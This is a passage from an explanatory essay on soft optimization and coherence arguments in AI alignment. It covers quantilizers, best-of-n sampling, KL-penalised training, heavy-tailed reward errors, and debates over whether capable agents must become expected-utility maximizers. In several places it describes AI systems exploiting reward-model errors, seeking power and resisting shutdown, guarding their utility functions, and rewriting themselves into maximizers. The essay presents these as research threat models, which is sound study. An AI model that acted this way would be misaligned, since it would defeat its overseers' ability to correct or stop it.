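| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 950.5 | 10 | 940.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.05 | 975.5 | 20 | 955.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 995.5 | 100 | 895.5 |
| Maximizer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The 0.1-quantilizer draws from the top 100 actions, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of taking the harmful one. Its expected harm is ten times that of the base distribution, the most the bound allows. The best q here is about 0.045, but finding it requires knowing how much hidden harm to expect from the base distribution. Jeremy Gillen's blog post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) suggests setting q from an estimate of how reliable the agent's scores are, so that the agent optimizes less hard when its scores are a poor measure of what people want. "Soft optimization" is the general name for limiting how hard an agent optimizes.

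The base also gives a quantilizer an advantage over Turner's satisficer on shutdown. The theorems in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* cover quantilizers too, but assume a uniform base, in which every outcome is equally likely. In the earlier example with three outcomes, one of them shutdown, such a quantilizer stays on with an average probability of 2/3, just like the maximizer. If the trusted source instead accepts shutdown 90% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 can at most double the remaining 10%, so it stays on at most 20% of the time, whatever its utility function.

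### The best policy within a limit

Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any policy (here, a way of assigning probabilities to actions) whose expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's for every non-negative cost function.

To see why, suppose a policy took some action a\* with probability greater than D(a\*)/q. If only a\* turned out to be costly, the policy's expected cost would be more than 1/q times the base's, which breaks the limit. So the limit on costs amounts to a cap on each action's probability. A quantilizer gets the most utility possible under that cap by giving the best action as much probability as it can have, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

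A commenter on the blog post *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of Taylor's work, since many other methods keep an agent close to a trusted policy. The theorem applies when designers can name a safe policy but know nothing about the costs except that they are low on average under that policy.

It also means that a quantilizer solves a maximization problem. Unlike the redescription of the twitching robot, this description could turn out false, because the designer fixes U, q and the base before the agent does anything. An agent that drew from the second-best tenth of actions, for example, would not fit it. But a quantilizer doesn't need to search through policies to find the best one. It can just sort the actions and draw one, so the maximization correctly describes the result but isn't a step in the mechanism.

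When the agent has to take many steps, each of which affects the next, it no longer has a simple list to sort. One extension of Taylor's idea finds the policy that maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for unusual behavior. The penalty depends on how much more often any situation occurs under the policy than under the base. Finding this policy takes about as much work as ordinary maximization. The agent in this version does maximize, although it maximizes the penalized reward instead of reward alone.

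The agent doesn't always pick the best action in either version. Its choices can even depend on useless options. If a designer adds 1,000 worthless actions to the example, each as likely as the original ones, the top tenth grows from 100 actions to 200. The quantilizer will now sometimes take the 150th-best action, which it never did before, while a maximizer's choice would stay the same.

Another objection is that a quantilizer is nearly equivalent to a perfect maximizer with a very narrow output. Picking one of 1,024 options takes ten binary digits, so a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 does roughly as well as a maximizer that can send only ten digits. Since some researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and found it unsatisfactory, the critic concluded that quantilizers fail too. But that conclusion depends on what the digits select. A maximizer that uses ten digits to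 choose among things a careful person might do is much less worrying than one that uses them to choose among arbitrary computer programs.

### What the designer has to supply

The quantilizer keeps its goal and uses it to choose actions. Its utility function is fixed. Without a utility function, the agent could only imitate the base distribution, and if the function were reversed, it would draw from the worst actions.

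Sorting requires the agent to compare its options. The official who could not rank literacy against longer lives could not tell which plans belong in the top tenth, so someone would have to rank the two for her. Because the agent ranks actions by expected utility, its ranking is also consistent.

A quantilizer scores actions by their outcomes, but its base distribution makes it also respond to how ordinary an action is. If two actions lead to the same outcome, and people often choose one but would never choose the other, the quantilizer may take the first but never the second. The aspiration-based designs do the same when they favor actions close to a person's.

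The designer has to be able to trust the base, because the bound only limits the quantilizer's expected harm relative to the base's. Ten times the base's expected harm may be unacceptable if that harm is already large. Even ordinary human behavior might be a bad base. Small actions can have enormous unforeseen effects, good and bad, which roughly cancel out on average. A quantilizer might make the bad effects ten times as likely without doing the same for the good ones. The bound would still hold, but it would be a multiple of a very large expected harm.

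### Many draws

The bound also covers only a single draw. If an agent quantilizes separately n times, a particular sequence of actions can become (1/q)^n times as likely as under the base distribution. With q = 0.1 and ten draws, that factor can reach ten billion.

Suppose a trading program decides each minute whether to buy or sell one share, and its base distribution is a fair coin toss. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. The chance that coin tosses would produce any particular harmful program is 1 in 2^1,000,000. But a quantilizer with q = 0.5 can double the probability of one choice each minute, from 1/2 to 1. If its scores happened to favor the trades that encode a harmful program, it would write that program without ever making an unusual trade.

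The example is contrived, and the problem disappears if the harm from each trade doesn't depend on the other trades, because the total expected harm is then still at most 1/q times the base's. The problem also disappears if the agent makes one draw from the best tenth of complete plans. But the agent then performs considerably worse than it would with separate draws, because it gets only a top-tenth plan for the whole job instead of a top-tenth choice at every step.

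One of the actions in the base could also be to build a maximizer. Suppose a person would do this with a probability of one in a million, and that it scores very well. A 0.1-quantilizer would then have a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing it. Over 100,000 independent draws, the chance of it happening at least once is about 63%, compared with about 10% when drawing directly from the base. If it happens, the quantilizer still follows its own rule, but the machine it built searches for the best action.

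A quantilizer therefore doesn't have the satisficer's problem, that rewriting itself might be an easy way to reach a target, but it can still rewrite itself by chance. A commenter on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* wrote that quantilizing agents can be reflectively stable, meaning that they would not want to replace their own decision rule, and that the researcher Alex Appel had work on this. That would rule out one route back to maximization, but it would not remove the dangerous action from the base distribution. The operators could also push the agent back toward maximization, because each slightly smaller q gives a slightly better score, so they will always be tempted to lower it further.

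### When imitating or maximizing is better

Quantilizing has the best guarantee only if the hidden part of an action's true value can lower that value but not raise it much. Carey worked out what happens otherwise. Suppose an action's true value is its score plus a hidden amount, which may be positive or negative. Suppose also that the hidden amount averages at least −k under the base distribution. In the example above, k = 1.

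If the hidden amount is never positive, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected score minus k/q. This is the guarantee in the table. If a policy multiplies some action's base probability by 1/q, and no action's by more than that, it can't guarantee more than the q-quantilizer does.

If the hidden amount can be very large and positive but never falls below −40, the 0.1-quantilizer is guaranteed only 950.5 − 40 = 910.5. In its worst case, all of its top 100 actions lose 40, while an enormous hidden benefit on some other action keeps the base's average acceptable. The maximizer can also lose 40, but it starts from 1,000, so it is guaranteed 960. If the hidden loss can be as large as 600, the maximizer is guaranteed only 400 and the quantilizer only 350.5, so imitating the base is better than both, at 499.5.

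If the hidden amount has no limit in either direction, only imitating the base distribution comes with any guarantee. Any departure from it might make a terrible action slightly more likely without also making the good actions that offset it more likely.

It is hard to know which of these situations an advanced AI would be in. An agent that can affect a great deal could do unlimited harm, which rules out the case that favors maximizing. It could also do a great deal of unforeseen good, and then imitation is the only safe choice. Quantilizing seems best suited to narrow tasks, where doing somewhat better than a person is enough and the score leaves out little good. Even there it fails if every high-scoring action is harmful, because no value of q would then select actions that are both good and safe.

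Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) ran an early test in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, placing simple learning agents in a grid of 25 squares. Up to four squares were really worth 0.9, and another appeared to be worth 1 but was worth 0. Two standard learning agents could not overcome the false reward, but quantilizing helped. With four good squares, an agent that chose at random among the five that looked best would average 4/5 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that always chose the best-looking square would get nothing.

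Carey then tried harder tasks with misleading scores. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its score measured how far it leaned. In another, a car was supposed to drive to a finish line, but its score measured how far to the right it was. The third was a pinball game in which a player could earn points forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from the better human attempts, which numbered between 380 and 3,835 per task.

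The maximizers exploited the scores in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 was much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. One of those, pinball, was the only task in which Taylor's guarantee applied. The poor result there may be because a quantilizer trained on a limited number of attempts only approximates the one in the theorem.

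### Best-of-n sampling

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But a rough one is easy to build by sampling 100 answers from a language model, scoring them, and returning one of the top ten at random. Developers more often use a simpler method called best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of n answers. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer.

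Best-of-n, like a quantilizer, caps how much more likely an answer can become than it was under the base distribution. It can only return an answer that is among its n samples, and the chance that a given answer is among them is at most n times its base probability. Best-of-10 therefore has the same cost bound as a 0.1-quantilizer, and by Taylor's theorem on quantilizers, its expected score can't be higher than the quantilizer's. In the example with 1,000 actions, best-of-10 has an average score of about 910 and an expected cost of 9.96, whereas the quantilizer has an average score of 950.5 and an expected cost of 10.

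The cap gets looser as n grows. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n gets worse once n passes a certain point. The same paper reports this effect on a set of school mathematics problems. Taking more samples at first made the answers more accurate, but with still more samples, the answers got higher scores from the reward model and were less often correct.

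They also found a limit on what any such method can guarantee. However it uses the samples and scores, there are cases where it falls short of a given better policy by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²),

where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the base model's answers, and C measures how far the better policy departs from the base. If the better policy is to draw from the truly best 1% of the base's answers, C is 100. With a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, ε² is 0.01 and the shortfall can be at least 0.25. So these methods need what a quantilizer needs, namely a good score and a base that already produces good answers reasonably often.

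Huang and colleagues' own method is guaranteed not to get worse with more samples. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the measure of success matters. They use win rate, which is how often an answer wins a head-to-head comparison, because it is closer than average reward to how developers train and test reward models. Best-of-n can still exploit the reward model's errors by this measure, but they give a simple variant that provably can't. They also show that earlier approaches fall short of the best possible win rate.

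### Training with a penalty

Developers also use reward models to train the language model itself. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model learns to produce answers that score well, but pays a penalty for moving away from the base model it started as. It maximizes

expected U − β × KL,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(new probability / base probability) over the answers that the new model gives. It is 0 if the model hasn't changed. According to *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), modern training after the initial phase generally has an objective of this form. The ideal solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

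base probability × exp(U/β).

This resembles quantilizing, but the penalty depends on an average, while a quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become. Suppose 999 of 1,000 equally likely answers score 0, and the last one scores 10 by mistake. With β = 1, the ideal trained model gives the mistaken answer e^10 / (999 + e^10), or about 96% of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer gives it 1% of the time, and would still do so if the mistaken score were a million. A larger β would fix this case, but it would also weaken the effect of correct scores, and a larger mistake would bring the problem back.

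The two methods turn out to be opposite ends of one family. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study limits based on Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α. As α approaches 1 it becomes KL. For a larger α, the best policy usually gives each answer a probability proportional to

base probability × (U − t)^(1/(α − 1))

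if U is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. At α = 2, an answer's extra weight is proportional to how far it exceeds the threshold, and Huang and colleagues' method uses a closely related penalty. As α grows without limit, the exponent shrinks to 0, so every answer above the threshold gets the same extra weight, which makes the policy a quantilizer. Increasing α thus moves the limit from the average change in probability towards the largest change.

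### When rare errors are enormous

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how badly the average can fail. It writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is what people really want and X is the error. In a light-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme rewards falls at least exponentially with their size, and in a heavy-tailed one it falls more slowly. The paper proves that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an expected reward as high as you like and a KL as close to 0 as you like.

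The construction makes an extremely high reward slightly more likely. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t², so the base model gets more than a million with a chance of 1 in 10^12. Raising that chance to 1 in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the expected reward, but the KL is only about 0.00015. If the chance of a reward above t were e^−t instead, the same change would require a KL of about 10. With the heavy tail, a model can therefore earn a huge reward with little KL by very rarely giving an extremely overrated answer. The rest of the time it behaves like the base model, so it is hardly any more useful than before. A 0.1-quantilizer could only raise the chance of the extreme reward from 1 in 10^12 to 1 in 10^11.

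By contrast, Kwa and colleagues proved that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can make the true value as high as you like.

They tested two reward models, and the results were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for answers that one of the models would score far too highly. Giving the highest-scoring answer they found 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the expected reward by less than 0.03. They concluded that catastrophic failure was unlikely with those models, but that future sources of reward might have heavier tails. The error and the true value are also probably not independent in practice, so the reassuring theorem may not apply.

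Quantilizers avoid the failure at any fixed q, but not as q shrinks. Kwa and colleagues also considered an agent that picks at random among options whose reward is above a threshold, which is what a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than it, then as the threshold rises, the expected true value falls back to what the base distribution already achieved. A very high reward then almost always comes from a large error, so selecting for it doesn't improve the true value. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on the same quantity and describes a worse case, in which raising the threshold, and so shrinking q, eventually lowers the true value.

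Zhang and colleagues tested whether a limit closer to the quantilizer's would help in training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. Ordinary reward models seem to be light-tailed, so the researchers made the tails heavier by raising scores to a power. For example, a power of 8 turns a score of 2 into 256. They trained the model with values of α from 1 to 10 and judged the results with a stronger reward model not used in training.

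With the KL penalty and heavy tails, training was unstable, and a higher score during training did not reliably mean a higher score from the stronger model. Larger values of α made the two scores rise together more consistently. The stronger model is only a stand-in for human judgment. Stretching the scores this way doesn't change the order of the answers, so it would not affect best-of-n sampling or a quantilizer that ranks answers directly by their scores. Both would still go wrong if the reward model ranked the answers wrongly.

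## Do coherence theorems show that capable agents must be maximizers?

According to the coherence argument, a very capable agent won't keep passing up things it wants, so designs that do will sooner or later give way to maximizers. A quantilizer does this when it draws its fiftieth-best action, since better ones were available by its own score. Armstrong's satisficer does it when it settles for nine paperclips although it could have had twenty. Supporters of the argument say that theorems in decision theory back it up, and critics deny that any theorem does.

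### The argument

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) gave an early version of the coherence argument in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*. He argued from what he called vulnerabilities, which use up an agent's resources and give it nothing it wants in return, because he thought it hard to argue that a machine with a complicated history would obey the axioms of decision theory. A machine that can rewrite its own program has a reason to remove every vulnerability it finds. In his Singularity Summit talk that year, Omohundro claimed as a theorem that an agent with no vulnerabilities must maximize expected utility. Machines that start from very different designs would therefore converge on the same design.

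Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). One of his examples is a person who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to get a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. Then she swaps the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom, both for free. She ends up with mushroom anyway and has one penny less. This is a dominated strategy, because she could have taken the mushroom slice at the start and kept the penny.

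The argument has two premises:

1. An agent that can't be represented as an expected utility maximizer is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.

It follows that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be representable as expected utility maximizers. Many who make this argument also predict that such systems will gather resources and resist shutdown. Omohundro expected this even of a chess program, since it can't win games if it is switched off.

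If the argument works, it doesn't affect the satisficer with a capped score, which is already a maximizer. But it would count against the other alternatives. Armstrong's satisficer violates independence, and an agent that can't compare some pairs of options violates completeness. People could still build such agents, but the agents would keep losing things they want. Removing the cause of the losses would turn them into maximizers, so over time they would come to satisfy the assumptions that their designers had left out.

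### What the theorems prove

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley goes through the results that people cite for the premise about dominated strategies and argues that no theorem establishes it.

| Theorem | What it assumes | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences between lotteries satisfy the four axioms | The agent ranks lotteries by expected utility |
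| Savage | Preferences satisfy a similar list of axioms, with no probabilities given | The same, with probabilities derived from the preferences |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences between propositions satisfy another list of axioms | A similar result |
| Dutch book | The agent bets according to its degrees of belief | Some set of bets guarantees a loss if and only if the beliefs break the laws of probability |
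| Cox | Degrees of belief satisfy certain axioms | They behave like probabilities |
| Complete class | Preferences are complete and transitive | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities |

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey show which agents we can represent as maximizers. They don't involve losses, so they don't show whether the remaining agents are any worse off.

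Dutch book arguments do involve losses, but they concern beliefs rather than preferences. Yudkowsky imagines someone who thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. For one apple, she can buy a bet that pays 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails. She values the bet at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so she accepts and is certain to lose 0.2 apples. Cox's theorem also concerns beliefs, so someone with coherent beliefs about coins can still have circular preferences about pizza.

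The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to what the argument needs. Suppose a walker doesn't know whether it will rain. Taking an umbrella scores 5 in rain and 3 in sunshine, taking nothing scores 1 and 6, and taking a hat scores 2 and 2. The umbrella beats the hat in either kind of weather, so the hat is dominated and is never the best choice, whatever the chance of rain. The umbrella is best if the chance of rain is above 3/7, and taking nothing is best if it is below. So a walker who avoids the dominated option acts as if she had some probability of rain in mind and maximized expected utility. But the example assumes she already has the scores. Someone who can't say whether being dry and encumbered is better than being wet and free can't fill them in, and the theorem doesn't apply to her.

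Yudkowsky considered Wald's theorem the real argument and admitted he didn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. A footnote in his essay describes his examples as intuitive arguments that "a coherence theorem ought to exist."

Thornley finds two gaps in Omohundro's proof, which ignores continuity and completeness. Ignoring completeness leads Omohundro to assume that an agent without circular preferences must have a full ranking. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic money pump covers only cycles. Someone might prefer onion to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom, but be indifferent between onion and mushroom. Her preferences are not transitive, but they contain no cycle, so the classic money pump does not apply.

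### Is the objection only about a definition?

Some commenters thought Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Yudkowsky uses the term for any result showing that an agent must look consistent in some way if it avoids some kind of self-defeating behavior, and many results fit that definition. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still calls von Neumann and Morgenstern's result the classical coherence theorem.

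Thornley replied that the broader definition doesn't help because, whatever kinds of self-defeat and consistency people have in mind, either no such theorem exists or it doesn't support the conclusion that advanced AI systems will be maximizers. One critic, for example, proved a small theorem about an agent that has a price for every switch between possible worlds. It shows that if nobody can profit by leading the agent round a loop of switches, the agent's preferences contain no cycles. This is a real theorem about avoiding losses, but having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. The critic also acknowledged that giving the agent a price for every switch assumes completeness.

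The best version of the reply is to concede this and add the missing assumptions to the premise, which is easily done. Plain-English summaries of theorems always leave some assumptions out. The repaired premise is that an agent that has complete and transitive preferences and avoids dominated strategies must maximize expected utility, and Thornley agrees that this is true. But defenders of the repaired argument have to show that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences, which is one of the claims their opponents deny.

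### Money pumps

Money-pump arguments are the usual defense of the axioms. They are meant to show that an agent that violates an axiom would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the most systematic set. None of these arguments is a theorem about capable agents, because whether an agent pays depends on what it knows and how it plans.

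Yudkowsky's pizza eater, for example, loses her penny only if she doesn't look ahead. Suppose she starts with onion and knows she will be offered three trades: onion for mushroom, then mushroom for pineapple, then pineapple and a penny for onion. She can see that she would accept the last trade, so taking the pineapple would leave her with onion and a penny less. She prefers mushroom to that, so she stops after the first trade and keeps her penny.

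Gustafsson presents a pump that works on people who do look ahead. The pizza eater again has onion. This time the exploiter first offers to let her keep it for a penny, with no further offers. If she refuses, he will offer pineapple, and if she refuses that, mushroom. She reasons backwards:

- At the last offer she would take mushroom, because she prefers it to onion.
- At the offer before that, her real choice would therefore be between pineapple and mushroom, so she would take pineapple.
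- At the start, her real choice is therefore between onion minus a penny and pineapple, so she pays the penny.

She has paid for a slice that she could have kept by refusing three times.

She could also keep it by deciding at the start to refuse everything and sticking to that plan. Gustafsson thinks this would be irrational, because she would be acting against her own preference when the mushroom arrives. If she instead changes her preferences to fit the plan, she gives up the circular preferences, in line with the argument's conclusion.

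Similar pumps work against people who make Allais's pair of choices. In Yudkowsky's version, someone prefers $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with a coin toss added, which she must win to get anything. A switch, initially set to the sure million, determines which prize she plays for. Before the toss, she pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If she wins the toss, she pays another penny to move it back.

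Again, someone who looked ahead wouldn't pay the first penny, but Gustafsson describes a case in which she pays too. Suppose she already has a ticket for the $5 million gamble if she wins the toss, and knows that after a win someone will offer to exchange it for the sure million. She would accept, so her ticket gives her a 50% chance of $1 million. She prefers the 45% chance of $5 million she would have without the offer, so she pays a penny now to prevent it, although she could have turned it down for free.

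This argument doesn't assume completeness. Thornley suspects that without completeness money pumps establish none of the other axioms. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, the full independence axiom and continuity do rely on it, but his arguments against circular preferences and Allais's pair of choices don't. If those arguments work, even an agent that can't compare some options has to avoid those two patterns. That doesn't make it a maximizer, because, as *Money-Pump Arguments* explains, the form of independence that doesn't require completeness is too weak to yield expected utility theory, even together with the other axioms.

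The answer then depends on the money-pump argument for completeness. Thornley thinks an agent can avoid the pump by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

For continuity, Gustafsson offers only what is "almost" a money-pump argument. Someone who would accept no risk of death, however small, for a second candy bar would pay the same fixed sum to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk or a one-in-a-trillion risk. That may be foolish, but she does get a lower risk of death in return. Some researchers even want machines that violate these axioms. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for two such violations, incomplete preferences and non-Archimedean utilities. The latter break continuity by making some outcomes matter more than any finite amount of others.

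### Will advanced AI avoid losses?

Gustafsson argues that rational agents satisfy the axioms, but the coherence argument depends on the claim that advanced AI systems will satisfy them. An agent that sticks to a plan against its later preferences might be irrational by Gustafsson's standard, but it loses no money. If engineers can build such an agent, calling it irrational gives us no reason to expect it to change.

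Omohundro argued that a self-improving machine would look for weaknesses in situations it had never met and remove them in advance. Evolution removes a weakness only if it comes up often enough to reduce the animal's number of offspring. His example was a male bird that mistook its reflection in his car's shiny bumper for a rival and flew into it for hours every day for a month.

The philosopher Adam Bales disputes this in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025). He accepts that engineers and AI systems themselves, pushed by competition, will work hard to make AI more capable. But he doubts that they will try to remove every possible weakness, because many successful organizations have not tried. For example, company boards survive even though they often decide by majority vote, which can give them circular preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and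 Alice prefer Z to X, then their board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even though each member may be perfectly consistent.

Bales thinks the benefits of being unexploitable are smaller than they look. A weakness does no harm if nobody exploits it, and only someone who knows the agent's preferences and controls the goods to be traded can exploit it. That person could often use threats or false information instead, which work just as well on an agent that satisfies every axiom.

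Coherence also has disadvantages. Working out which choice maximizes expected utility is intractable when the agent distinguishes very many possible states of the world. *Math for AI safety* likewise calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of the classical picture. And an agent with circular preferences may not want a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and could build a successor that keeps the first two preferences but prefers A to C. The successor would pay to exchange C for A, which the original agent regards as paying to make things worse.

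Bales concludes that AI systems probably won't be perfectly unexploitable, but he expects some pressure in that direction, especially in situations that are common and carry a serious risk of exploitation. This seems a reasonable estimate, though his examples of boards and governments are weaker evidence about machines that can inspect and edit their own preferences, because a board can't edit the preferences of its members.

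Bales adds that even if we knew an agent avoided all losses, we could infer little about how it would behave, because any behavior maximizes some utility function, including the twitching robot's. To predict anything, we have to restrict what the utility function can be about.

### A theorem without trades

John Wentworth (2024), an AI alignment researcher, proves a theorem with such a restriction in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. At each step, the agent's current state and action fully determine the next state. The agent can see the whole state and has no other memory. Its goal assigns value only to the state at some final time.

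The theorem is that some policies are optimal for no goal of this kind except the trivial one, on which all final states are equally good. A robot that can move between a hall, a kitchen and a garage in one step, but always stays where it is, has such a policy. It stays in the hall when it could reach the kitchen, so if its policy is optimal, ending in the hall must be at least as good as ending in the kitchen. It also stays in the kitchen when it could reach the hall, so the kitchen must be at least as good as the hall. The same reasoning applies to the garage, so all three rooms must be equally good, and the robot can't be steering towards any particular one.

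The general proof links such equalities together. If a policy ends in X from one starting point and in Y from another, and could have reached either state from both, X and Y must have the same value. If the equalities connect all the final states, the policy is optimal only for the trivial goal. If they don't, Wentworth shows how to construct a non-trivial goal for which the policy is optimal.

This theorem answers two common objections. It involves no trades and no exploiter, so the objection that nobody is money-pumping AI systems doesn't apply. The other objection is that every agent can be redescribed as maximizing something. If the goal could reward each step along the way, the robot's policy would be optimal for a goal that rewards staying put. But when only the end is rewarded, some policies can't be redescribed this way. Wentworth says the result also extends to approximately optimal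 agents.

The theorem's result depends heavily on this restriction, though. In an example from the comments, a policy always goes straight ahead, so an agent that enters by the front door ends up in prize room A and one that enters by the side door ends up in prize room B, though either room can be reached from either door. If only the final room counts, the policy is optimal only if A and B are equally good. But if the final state includes a record of the route, a goal that awards three points for having gone straight makes the policy optimal. Wentworth agreed with this analysis. His theorem therefore assumes that value lies in outcomes, meaning strictly the state in which the world ends up, and can't show that capable agents must value only that.

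He answers that systems with other goals have little effect on distant parts of the world. He argues that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave at least approximately as if it maximizes a utility function over things far away. One commenter thought this went too far, since an agent can care about the future and plan for it without maximizing any quantity. The aspiration-based agent that wants 2.5 apples is an example.

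The theorem also doesn't settle whether preferences must be complete, because it defines preferences by choices. Suppose an agent has a preferential gap between X and Y, and X+ is a slightly better version of X. The agent always picks X+ over X, but in one state it picks Y over X+, and in another it picks X over Y. By the theorem's reasoning, all three must have the same value, as if the agent didn't care about the improvement. The agent would lose that improvement if it gave up X+ for Y and then Y for X. Thornley's rule would prevent this, but the agent would have to remember that it had turned down X+, and Wentworth's agent has no memory beyond the current state.

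Wentworth calls the theorem a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. The proof fails if the agent can't see the whole state. He also wants a theorem that derives the agent's probabilities along with its values, as the arguments for expected utility aim to do.

### Pressure towards coherence

The coherence argument could also still hold as a claim about incentives. Katja Grace of AI Impacts identifies three ways the disadvantages of incoherence might change AI systems. An agent might correct its own preferences, its makers might correct them, or more coherent competitors might displace it.

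Grace imagines an assistant that offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership. An observer could call the assistant consistent by supposing it likes agreeing to things. But if it actually wants the user to have a better membership and more money, it has a reason to change, whatever an observer might say. So for Grace, whether an agent has a reason to change depends on what is going on inside it.

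She also thinks the changes would usually make an agent more goal-directed. An agent that treats a red ball as worth anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing one exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less and get more of what it wants. This is plausible, but Grace presents it as a guess. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

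Grace has also raised a problem for her own argument. It isn't clear that an incoherent agent has any reason, by its own standards, to become coherent. Suppose it values an apple at exactly $1 and also at exactly $2. It can swap one apple for $2, the $2 for two apples, those for $4 and the $4 for four apples, and regard every swap as even. It must therefore treat one apple as being as good as four. If someone trades it back from four apples to one, we see a loss, but the agent's own valuations also imply that it has lost nothing. It could remove the conflict by becoming more consistent, but it seems to have as much reason to become less consistent. Grace observes that people tend to become more coherent over time, and asks for an explanation that would also cover alien minds.

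Pressure from makers and competitors avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the agent judges itself. A company that sells gym assistants will fix one that wastes its customers' money. *Agency and Coherence* makes the argument from competition using simple replicators with fixed reflexes. Replicators that never double back more often reach the situations that help them reproduce, and once they are common, they have an incentive to exploit those that do double back. But this kind of selection favors consistency about whatever helps an agent survive or sell. An agent could avoid wasting money and computing time and still be unable to compare the value of literacy with that of longer lives.

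Developers could also apply the pressure on purpose. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using such theorems to evaluate AI models without a set of correct answers. One test uses Afriat's theorem, which concerns purchases made on a budget. Suppose a model buys basket X when Y is cheaper, and at other prices buys Y when X is cheaper. No utility function that values the money saved can explain both purchases. The paper also proposes regularization, here meaning a term added to a model's training to favor consistency. If developers adopted it, their models might become more like maximizers because of that choice, not because a theorem made it inevitable.

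### Do the theorems keep goals fixed?

Gustafsson holds an agent's preferences constant throughout each test. Critics object that a real agent might revise them partway through. He answers that if an agent must abandon its circular preferences to avoid paying, the argument against those preferences has succeeded. That is a fair defense of the axioms, but it means the test can't show that an agent will keep its preferences. For example, someone who ranks onion first this year and pineapple first next year can satisfy every axiom in both years.

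Changing goals can waste effort, which Grace compares to two people who want to go to different places and keep taking turns at the wheel. Omohundro, like Ngo, expected machines to guard their utility functions, and thought they would lock away copies of them. But this assumes that the machine already cares about what happens later and expects its future self to affect it. An agent that cares only about the task in front of it has no reason to do this. A summary of Omohundro's work on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems (2007), claims only that "almost all" systems will protect their utility functions, and mentions exceptional ones that will want to modify theirs.

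## Can an agent with incomplete preferences avoid losses without becoming a maximizer?

The coherence argument depends heavily on whether an agent that can't compare some of its options must lose something as a result. Thornley argues that it doesn't have to. He also wants to build such agents, because he thinks they would let people switch them off.

### Gaps and ties

Someone who prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them, or she may have a preferential gap. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley gives the example of two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills. If she is indifferent between the pots, adding an eleventh bill to one will make her prefer it. She may also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, but adding a dollar to the egg may not give her one. In that case she has a preferential gap.

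No utility function fits her preferences, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar. The dollar would then be worth nothing to her, but she likes dollars.

An observer who sees only an agent's choices can still find that its preferences are incomplete, given enough choices. A single choice can't show this, because if preferring an option just means choosing it, the agent prefers whatever it picks. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley counts an agent as preferring X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and as lacking a preference if it sometimes chooses X and sometimes Y. If it still sometimes chooses each after one is made slightly better, it has a gap in its preferences.

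### A loss that nothing forces

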